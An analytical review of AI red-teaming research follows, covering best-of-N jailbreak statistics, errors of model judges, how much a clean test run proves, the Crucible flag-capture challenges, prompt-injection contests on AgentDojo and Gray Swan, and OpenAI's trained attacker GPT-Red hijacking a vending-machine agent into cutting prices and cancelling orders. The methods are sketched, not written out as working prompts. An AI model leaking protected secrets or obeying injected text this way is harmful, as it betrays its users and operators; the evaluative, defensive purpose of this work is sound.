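An average success rate is not enough to predict the effect of more tries, because the chance of success varies between requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate this variation. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* tries is roughly proportional to *N*^−α, where α depends on how many requests have a tiny chance of success. If α is 0.4, ten times as many tries cut that share to about 40% of what it was. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

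They also found that which of two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was more effective depended on the number of tries. An attack that makes small random changes to the text of a request did worse than one called ADV-LLM on a single try, but had overtaken it by 15 tries.

A new attack should at least succeed more often than sending the plain request repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from a large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered requests only once. Sending each unaltered request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0, succeeded on 83% of them. In the original study, a single unaltered try succeeded on 31%, the best jailbreak on 88%, and many of the other jailbreaks on less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are only roughly comparable,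 but repetition may explain much of the success of most of the elaborate methods.

Newer models are also more likely to give a harmful reply at least once when a request is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to each of five models 10,000 times. Their judge found a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, and to 74.0% after 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few tries per request, but less safe beyond about 1,000.

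### Requests that were never harmful

The 83% also reflects the choice of the 160 requests, many of which Chouldechova and colleagues found to be harmless. Under "adult content", one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies that the requests were supposed to violate. Even with one try and no jailbreak, the models in the original study complied with 31% to 52% of the requests, and with as many as 94% in some categories.

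They then compared all ten requests in the "political activities" category with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, and a model that answers yes and asks for details hasn't produced any. The original study had reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Yet in the study's sample replies, Llama 3 refused the only request that clearly violated the policy.

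A model scores better on a list like this if it refuses ordinary questions. The list also makes comparisons between categories unreliable, since a model may appear weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the requests about adult content are milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the two categories would make sense if both sets of requests were drawn from what real users ask.

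### How judge errors distort a comparison

Even with the same requests and the same number of tries, the judge can create a difference between two models. Let *a* be the true rate of failure. The judge flags a share of these real failures equal to its true positive rate (TPR). The remaining 1 − *a* of the replies are acceptable, and the judge wrongly flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two gives

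expected measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both truly fail 50% of the time. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. For the first system, it catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable replies, so the measured failure rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. For the second, it catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 30% of the acceptable replies, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much less safe, although both are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

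Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a paper by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer. Judges' error rates can also differ between attacks, since attacks that add strings of gibberish may produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones.

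If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For both systems above, this gives 0.30 ÷ 0.60, the correct 50%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the error rates from a human-labelled sample and reporting a margin of error that allows for its size. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 30% and a measured rate of 30%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would account for the measurement. About 200 human labels would narrow the range of uncertainty to ten percentage points.

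*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to set a pass mark. A company that accepts a true failure rate of 5% would have to allow a measured rate of 19% if its judge had the error rates of the first system above.

The correction depends on people having checked the judge on similar replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that one judge of transaction-handling AI agents caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If such a judge reports a failure rate of 10% and raises no false alarms, the true rate is about 50%. If it reports 0%, a reader without human labels can't put any upper limit on the true rate.

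### Model judges checked against people

Some recent comparisons of model judges with human raters are encouraging. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of jailbreaks in Indian languages, the success rates based on a model judge's ratings and on people's ratings differed by 5 to 9 percentage points. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people called 136 of 300 replies unsafe and GPT-4o called 150 unsafe. But totals can be similar even when the judge and the people disagree about many individual replies. GPT-4o would have reached 150 by flagging all 136 replies that people called unsafe and 14 others, or by flagging only 100 of the 136 and 50 others.

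*MultiBreak* (2026) compared judges with people separately for five target models, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Agreement between people and a GPT judge was especially low for replies from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. For the same replies from these models, two newer judges produced success rates that differed by about 30%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. It tested five kinds of attack on four models. People labelled 6,642 replies that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and they were right less than 60% of the time on average. Guessing would have scored 50%.

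Judges don't necessarily get nearly half of all replies wrong, because the sample left out every reply that StrongREJECT hadn't flagged, including the plain refusals that are easiest to judge. If 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, and a judge classifies all of those and 57 of the other 100 correctly, its accuracy is 95.7%. But an attack success rate depends on the number of flagged replies, so mistakes about those matter most.

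Such mistakes distort the success rate more when an attack gets repeated tries, because the formula for repeated tries applies to false alarms too. Suppose a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags one reply in 100. If the mistakes are independent, 392 tries per request will produce a "success" on 98% of requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of a request had the highest measured success rate. After the researchers corrected for false alarms, it had the lowest.

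Angell and colleagues also used StrongREJECT as their judge, so some of the rare replies it flagged as harmful may have been harmless. A false alarm rate of one in 10,000 replies would be enough to flag 63% of the requests. The rate was probably lower than that for Olmo, because only 17.9% of its requests were flagged, but it may have been higher for other models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting the request as a successful attack. Adding more judges helps less, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Human labels are still needed, ideally for each combination of attack and target.

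### What a run with no failures shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts these criticisms of safety benchmarks but calls it an overcorrection to conclude that the benchmarks are close to worthless. Anyone can calculate in advance what a test of a given size could establish, and the answer depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

A model that fails on a share *p* of requests has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of getting through *n* independent requests without a failure. AdvBench, a popular list of harmful requests, has 520 requests. If a model passes all of them, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such runs. Three divided by the number of requests approximates this upper limit.

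Kaur also asks how much a clean run should shift the odds between a model failing at a given rate and failing at half that rate. The last column of the table shows how many requests a clean run must contain to multiply the odds of the lower rate by ten.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean run on 520 requests | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5% | Requests needed to shift the odds tenfold |
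|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which is plenty for a failure that occurs once in 100 requests but too few for one that occurs once in 1,000. For the rarest and most catastrophic harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

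Whether a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run also depends on the rates being compared. If 520 requests are used to decide between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 1.3, while a single failure multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run multiplies the odds of the lower rate by 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average.

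These calculations treat each request as an independent trial, but requests often aren't independent. If 520 requests come in families of 25 similar ones, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each family makes them equivalent to about 153 independent requests. A human attacker who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

That one trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed requests. Suppose a team of experts would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed list would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a harm that an unsafe model produces once in 1,000 requests. But if the team would also break 85% of acceptably safe models, its failure raises the odds only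 1.5 times. These percentages are invented. A developer would have to test the team, or an automated attacker, on a model already known to be unsafe to get real ones, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports such a result.

A clean run also covers only the kinds of request on the list. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmark requests resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the users' messages. This is unsurprising because most users aren't attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow a better comparison.

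Researchers can estimate the probability of a rare failure without waiting for one to occur. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each request would produce a harmful output and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe and collected harmful replies from the altered version. They then gave less weight to replies the original model was less likely to write. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. Both methods still need a reliable definition of harm, and the second needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

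Red-teamers who only want to find examples of failures don't need these calculations, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt them from the conditions for comparing rates. Kaur treats a reproduced failure as strong evidence that a model is capable of the behaviour, but a run without failures as almost no evidence that it is incapable. Someone still has to check that the example meets the criterion for a failure, because the judge may have misclassified it.

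## Crucible: manual and automated attempts on the same challenges

Crucible, a website run by the security company Dreadnode, offers puzzles built around AI systems. According to Dreadnode, a user solves one by capturing its "flag", a secret string of characters. Nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded, which makes attackers easier to compare. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these challenges over 400 days, up to March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

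### How users win a flag

In the simplest challenges, the target model's system prompt contains the flag and an instruction to keep it secret. In others, the flag is in a hidden database table that the model can read, or the user has to make the model produce a particular phrase or run a command. The site checks captured flags automatically, so wrong guesses don't count. The bookshop's name search would be almost as reliable as this check if the chatbot protected a random code instead of a murderer's name. But this kind of contest tests only the goals its designers chose.

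Users could type into a chat page or send requests from a program, for which the site supplied sample code. Only 1.97% of attempts captured a flag. The rate ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, brig1, which users attempted 55,201 times. The median user made 18 attempts, while one user made 37,698, more than a sixth of the dataset. To keep such users from dominating the results, Mulla and colleagues counted all of a user's attempts on a challenge as one case, solved or unsolved.

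### Which sessions counted as automated

The researchers had to infer from the logs who was using a program. They divided the attempts into sessions, each a series of requests from one user to one challenge with no gap longer than five minutes. They classified sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and those with ten requests or fewer as manual. They also labelled 159 sessions themselves.

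They then trained a classifier to label the less obvious sessions. It relied most on the number of requests, followed by the variety of IP addresses and the regularity of the timing. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o read the sessions that the classifier rated as likely to be automated. According to the study, a flag from either model was enough to count a session as automated, and 868 of 19,823 sessions were counted. But GPT-4o alone flagged 881, so some other step must have removed a few. Mulla and colleagues think they probably mislabelled some manual sessions as automated.

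The table gives the results by user and challenge. A case is hybrid if the user had both manual and automated sessions on the same challenge.

| Method | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 241 | 69.5% |
| – automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| – hybrid | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

The study states that 5.2% of users employed automation, but 5.2% is the share of cases that were automated (347 of 6,627). The share of users could be higher or lower.

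Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out. Their hybrid cases did worse than the purely automated ones, which seems to count against this advice. However, many hybrid users may have changed methods because they were stuck, in which case they were working on problems they had already failed to solve.

### Solve times that don't fit together

Users who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated solutions. The study calls this a 5.2-fold difference, but 11.6 divided by 1.5 is 7.7. It also gives a median of 22.07 minutes for all successful users. The median of a combined group always lies between the medians of its parts, so at least one of the three medians must be wrong or measure something different.

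The study is also inconsistent about which challenges favour people. It reports that manual solutions were 13 minutes faster on challenges that require systematic exploration, then concludes that automation excels at methodical tasks. It also reports that automated solutions to a challenge called popcorn took 82 minutes and manual ones 167, but its table shows that nobody solved popcorn by hand.

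The text and the table also appear to disagree about solving times for a challenge called whatistheflag4. The text gives 3.9 minutes for manual solutions and 25.8 minutes for automated ones, while the table gives averages of 321 hours and 0.6 hours. The times in the text are probably medians. The averages can be much longer because the clock runs from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including any breaks. Ten people who gave up and came back four months later would be enough to produce the 321-hour average.

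Even correct medians would be poor evidence of which method is faster. As Mulla and colleagues point out, someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, so people use programs on the harder problems. Dreadnode's *What is the Flag* also offers beginners walkthroughs for three of the challenges. If these were online during the study, some of the fastest solvers may have been following them.

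### Whether automation caused the higher success rate

The labels partly depend on persistence. Someone who gives up after three messages counts as a manual failure, and any session with more than 1,000 requests counts as automated. The rule can also bias the comparison against automation, since a program that captures a flag on its fourth request counts as a manual success.

The study reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. If every attempt independently had the same 1.97% chance of success, 8 attempts would capture a flag about 15% of the time and 472 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. Automated sessions would succeed far more often even though their individual attempts were no better. Mulla and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it can't predict their results, because the challenges differ so much in difficulty and many users had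 several sessions.

The figure of 472.5 attempts can't be an average over all 868 automated sessions, because those sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the dataset. If the manual average is right, the automated sessions averaged at most about 72 attempts. In the same illustration, a session of 72 attempts would still succeed 76% of the time.

Persistence undermines the result if the question is whether programs make better attacks than people, since the programs may only have made more of them. But a company that wants to know whether its chatbot will leak a secret may not care how clever each attempt is. One automated session on the popcorn challenge failed 613 times before the chatbot revealed the hidden table, in a reply that also refused the request. Few people would have typed that many messages. One user working by hand solved a challenge on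 the twelfth attempt by disguising the request as a game.

Users also chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program probably know more about attacking models. The CSET researcher who won DEF CON's 2024 contest called the automatic testing tools in another framework "a huge boost", but found Crucible's web page the easiest way to take part. Dreadnode's *Welcome to Crucible* describes the site as an educational "AI hacking playground", and 41% of the users in the study never solved a challenge, so the manual group probably included many beginners. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, warns for this reason that the average participant in an open contest is a misleading measure of human attackers.

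Differences in the challenges explain less of the gap. If the manual users had attempted the same mix of challenges as the automated users, with their success rate on each unchanged, they would have solved about 48%. Two challenges, popcorn and deeptweak, had no manual solutions and few manual users. Without them, the success rates are about 54% for manual users and 72% for automated users, so the gap shrinks from 22 percentage points to about 18.

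Automated attempts had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges, but 17 of the 30 had fewer than ten automated cases each. On the challenge called turtle, where the target could run commands on a computer, automation's 75% success rate seems to come from only four users. The results for single challenges are therefore weak evidence about which tasks suit automation.

The overall gap is too large and too consistent to be an accident of sampling. Users who automated captured more flags, but it is unclear how much of their advantage came from the programs and how much from their own skill and determination. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning participants to work with or without a program. Limiting both groups to the same number of attempts would then show whether the programs' attempts were better or only more numerous.

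Dreadnode, which employs the study's authors, has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Spyglass, which it calls "an AI red teaming product", according to SecurityWeek. Dheekonda and colleagues, who built the company's later red-teaming agent, cite the 69.5% and 47.6% success rates as "motivating the case for agentic automation". These rates support that agent only indirectly, because the automated attempts on Crucible included simple brute force and people had set up the programs.

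### Language models on the same challenges

Both groups in the Crucible study were people, some of whom used programs. In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had language models attack the challenges. They gave 12 models the same descriptions and starter code that people receive for 70 Crucible challenges, some of which don't involve language models. Each model wrote and ran its own code for up to 100 steps and was not allowed to give up. Most models had ten runs per challenge. The models submitted 73,182 wrong flags in total, some plainly invented, and the site rejected them automatically.

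Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. It solved 43 of the 70 challenges (61%) at least once, but succeeded in only 46.9% of its runs.

Dawson and colleagues also published human results for 27 of the challenges. On average across these challenges, 45% of the people who tried a challenge solved it, and Claude succeeded in 47% of its runs. However, people and Claude often succeeded on different challenges.

| Challenge | People who solved it | Claude's successful runs | Best model's successful runs | Target model |
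|---|---|---|---|---|
| whatistheflag4 (reveal a secret) | 41 of 73 (56%) | 100% | 100% | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| turtle (run a forbidden command) | 4 of 69 (6%) | 10% | 10% | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| extractor2 (reveal protected text) | 99 of 444 (22%) | 0% | 0% | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| puppeteer4 (produce a set phrase) | 44 of 73 (60%) | 0% | 20% | Mixtral, then Llama 3.3 |
| popcorn (read a hidden table) | 10 of 26 (38%) | 0% | 0% | Mixtral, then Llama 3.3 |

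At least one person solved each of the 27 challenges, while no model solved extractor2, popcorn, librarian, brig1 or brig2. People may have found attacks that the models could not, but the models may also have had a harder task on four of these five challenges. According to the earlier Crucible study, the target of those four changed from Mixtral 8x7B to the newer Llama 3.3 70B on 25 March 2025. Many of the people had probably attacked Mixtral, while at least some of the models, such as a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated May 2025, must have attacked Llama.

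The exception is extractor2, whose listed target was GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout. More than a fifth of the people who tried it succeeded, but the models failed in all of their more than 100 runs. This is good evidence that people did better than the models of early 2025, at least on that challenge. On popcorn, all 11 users who succeeded in the earlier study had used automation, and the models later failed.

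Dawson and colleagues also claim that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. They compared the minutes a model spent working with the calendar time between a person's first attempt and the solution. The people who solved the turtle challenge took 1,296.5 hours on average, or 54 days, and presumably did other things during that time. Models are probably still much faster on many of these tasks, but nobody can calculate how much faster without knowing how long the people worked.

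Attacking models have improved since then. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's professional capture-the-flag test, with twelve tries per task. That test covers ordinary hacking rather than attacks on AI, but the score suggests a current model would solve many more of Crucible's challenges than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The targets are also dated, and models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo are probably much easier to fool than current models.

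## Two prompt-injection contests with opposite results

On Crucible, people and language models attacked the same challenges, but the targets behind them sometimes differed. Two other studies compared people with an automated attacker on the same prompt-injection scenarios. In the October 2025 study, at least one person succeeded on each scenario, while a search program succeeded on 69% of them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its attacking model had succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. Automated attackers improved a great deal in those nine months, but the two studies probably also counted people's successes differently.

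### People against a search program

People had also done better in earlier comparisons. In 2024 the data company Scale AI had people attack models protected by several recent defences, using long conversations. The attackers succeeded on more than 70% of harmful requests. Reported success rates for automated attacks on the same defences were below 10%, but those attacks sent only one message, so part of the people's advantage may have come from having more turns.

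In *The Attacker Moves Second*, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that a defence should be tested against attackers who have studied it and adapted to it. They attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests of most of the 12 had found attack success rates near zero.

Many of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an AI agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's task, such as adding an outsider to the company's chat. The attacker controls only a piece of text that the agent reads while working on the user's task. Software checks what the agent did, so success rarely depends on someone's judgment of a reply.

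The automated attacker was a search program. It kept a pool of earlier attempts and repeatedly gave some of them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote new versions. The program tried each version on the target, and a separate model scored the result from 1 to 10. The scores showed which failures had come close, which a pass-or-fail result would not have done.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with a first prize of $8,000. The site disguised the models' names, and participants were not told that a defence might be present. The site accepted an attack only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The researchers dropped this condition when they counted successes, but participants had to meet it during the contest.

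Contestants and the search program both attempted 29 scenarios, each a combination of tasks, model and defence. At least one contestant succeeded on each scenario. The program succeeded on 20 (69%), with up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the program.

### Hundreds of people and one run

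The 100% is the share of scenarios that at least one participant broke. Suppose each participant had a 3% chance of breaking any given scenario. A typical participant would break about one of the 29. But if 200 such people tried every scenario independently, they would have a better than 90% chance of breaking all 29 between them.

The program had one run per scenario, with no restarts. Its results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect that several runs per scenario would help it significantly. Three runs would break 97% of scenarios if every run had an independent 69% chance of success, but extra runs would change nothing if the program always failed on the same nine scenarios. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these extremes and could be measured only with repeated runs.

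The researchers also caution that contest entrants range from experts to beginners, and that some send the same thing repeatedly. They note that people write more slowly than programs, so counting queries makes a program look inefficient even when it finishes sooner. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, though the researchers would have preferred everyone to make the same number of attempts on each.

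They still describe people as more efficient per query, with the best participant needing as few as 50. The query limit in this comparison seems to apply to each participant separately. If so, 200 people with 50 queries each could have sent 10,000 in total, compared with the program's 800.

The comparison with individuals is fairer, but a lead of about two scenarios is small, and the winner was the best of three people keen enough to attempt every scenario. The pooled result is still useful to a company that wants to know whether its agent is safe, because in nine of the 29 scenarios the program would have reported no problem with an agent that somebody in the crowd could hijack.

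The same participants look much less successful if every submission counts separately. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini succeeded. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was higher with a defence called Spotlighting (43.7%) than without it (28.8%). Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable, but the scoring rules could also explain the difference. The contest rewarded short attacks, so anyone who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and each success raised the rate.

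### An attacker trained against defenders

The 2025 search program used a general-purpose model with no special training for the job. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company trained an attacker through self-play, in which attacking and defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red writes an attack, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders earn a reward when they resist the attack and complete the user's original task, so they gain nothing by refusing all work.

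Self-play also discourages repetition, because GPT-Red's defenders learn to resist a repeated attack and the attacker then has to find another. DeepMind's early attacker, by contrast, got stuck asking questions about invisibility. OpenAI gave this self-play training as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs.

The training covered many simulated situations, each with a threat model that specified what GPT-Red could control and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red could control, for example, part of a file, a banner on a web page, or the body of an email.

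OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest that were not in its training, using an internal copy of the contest's environments. The target was GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

### What the 13% might count

Gray Swan, the company behind Arena, ran the original contest, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants, who made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. Participants averaged 585 attempts each, but the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

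Participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. They inserted their text, read the agent's response and could revise the attack as often as they liked before asking for a verdict. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model checked whether its final reply kept the attack hidden from the user. An attack did not count as a success if the agent took the harmful action but mentioned something suspicious.

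GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main rounds and received the fewest attempts of any model, under 9,000. Several other models started to fail more often between their 4,000th and 9,000th attempt. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found working strategies and were reusing them. The contest may have ended before participants could do the same with GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's announcement describes the 13% as the share of scenarios on which people succeeded, but doesn't define success for a group of people. The figure can't be the share of attempts that succeeded in the contest, because only 8.5% of attempts succeeded against even the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

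It also can't be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Dziemian and colleagues compiled a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each model in each scenario. The collection has 109 attacks against GPT-5.1, so they must come from at least 13 scenarios. The two main rounds had 37 scenarios, so people broke at least 35% of the scenarios GPT-5.1 was tested on. If it was tested on only half of the 37 because it was added late, they broke about 70% or more.

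Across all 13 models, 8,648 of the 67,634 attacks participants submitted for a verdict succeeded, which is also 13%. This may be a coincidence, since it is a share of submissions rather than scenarios and covers many models besides GPT-5.1. The GPT-5.1 figure might instead be an average over individual participants, or the result of replaying some of their attacks in OpenAI's copy. Either would be a legitimate statistic, but neither would measure the same thing as the 100% figure from 2025.

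### Where the reversal comes from

The table compares the conditions of the two studies. OpenAI did not publish separate details about the human participants in the second study, so those come from the original contest.

| | Search program (2025) | GPT-Red (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Several models with added defences | GPT-5.1 |
| People | Usually fewer than 500 per scenario | 464 in the whole contest |
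| People's attempts | No equal allowance | Under 9,000 in total on GPT-5.1 |
| Program's attempts | One run of up to 800 queries per scenario | Not published |
| Program's training | None for this task | Self-play against defending models |
| People's feedback | Pass or fail, and a score | The agent's response, then a verdict on request |
| Program's feedback | The target's output and a score from 1 to 10 | The target's responses |
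| What the attack had to do | Cause the harmful action | Cause it and, in most scenarios, hide it |
| When people succeed | Anyone succeeds once | Not defined |

People's success rate probably fell from 100% to 13% mainly because the two contests counted successes differently. If one success by anyone is enough to break a scenario, people in the second contest broke every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 35% on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model. The choice of target therefore also matters a great deal, but even on the hardest target this pooled rate was above 13%.

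The rule about hiding the attack made the second contest harder. Fewer than half of the attacks that got GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action also passed the other checks. GPT-Red presumably had to meet the same condition in OpenAI's copy. But a language model judged the final replies, and in some scenarios another simulated the agent's tools. If OpenAI used different models for these roles, the same attack could get a different result.

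Training is the most likely reason for GPT-Red's high score. OpenAI also compared it with GPT-5.5, which had instructions for the task but no special training. They were tested on ten scenarios in which the attacker tries to make a coding agent leak data, and GPT-Red succeeded on more of them and used fewer tokens. Ten scenarios is a small test, but both attackers faced the same agent, so this comparison is better evidence for the value of training than the contest with people.

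GPT-Red may also have benefited from attacking a familiar family of models. An early version had already found a class of attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI calls this class "novel", but the most successful strategy on Dziemian and colleagues' list from the contest has the same name. People had used it in nearly 14,000 attempts, 4.3% of which succeeded across all the models. The two may not be identical, because OpenAI's figure is for direct attacks and the contest's is for indirect ones. If they are closely related, GPT-Red's strength was in carrying out an idea that people had already used.

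The search program, by contrast, had been less effective against OpenAI's models. In its wider tests, with no defence in place, it succeeded on every scenario against Gemini 2.5 Pro but on only 75% against GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting lowered its success rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47%. Its 69% success rate on the shared scenarios therefore depends on which models those scenarios included.

On the available evidence, GPT-Red is a much stronger attacker than the 2025 search program, and probably stronger than most individual contestants. It is less clear whether it beats several hundred of them together. OpenAI could find out by giving people and GPT-Red the same copy of the scenarios and the same total number of attempts, then counting how many scenarios each side breaks at least once.

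### The vending machine

Attackers outside a contest usually know less about their target. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent from Andon Labs that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could watch the agent's actions. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

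The trial shows that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system. But it had no human comparison, and a thief would not normally have an accurate simulation to practise on. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the results.

### A failure rate of 0.05%

OpenAI built GPT-Red mainly to make its own models more resistant to attack. After training GPT-Red, the company used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails against about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. OpenAI also reports that this training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests.

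This is a large improvement against GPT-Red, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist other attackers. GPT-5.6 had learned from GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red could revise a prompt after a failure but had finished training before GPT-5.6 existed. The defender moved second, the reverse of the test that *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends. A person or a newly trained attacker might try attacks that GPT-Red never did. In the HarmBench experiment, too, a model trained to withstand one attack improved less against attacks that worked differently.

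The two figures also measure different things, since the 84% is a share of scenarios and the 0.05% is an average over single attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed at least once about a third of the time. In practice, the chance probably varies between attacks, and most may never work while a few work often.

OpenAI has some evidence beyond GPT-Red's own attacks. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. But OpenAI acknowledges that, as it scaled up self-play further, it found new threats that could break existing models.

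### Anvil and the bounty hunters

Anthropic set a more demanding human benchmark for its own automated attacker. In its safety roadmap, it aimed for a method that "outperforms the collective contributions from the hundreds of participants in our bug bounty", a programme that pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

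The test used jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Attackers had to get answers to eight dangerous questions past three generations of the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared its system with the best human submission for each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation. The system did better on 23 and tied on one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

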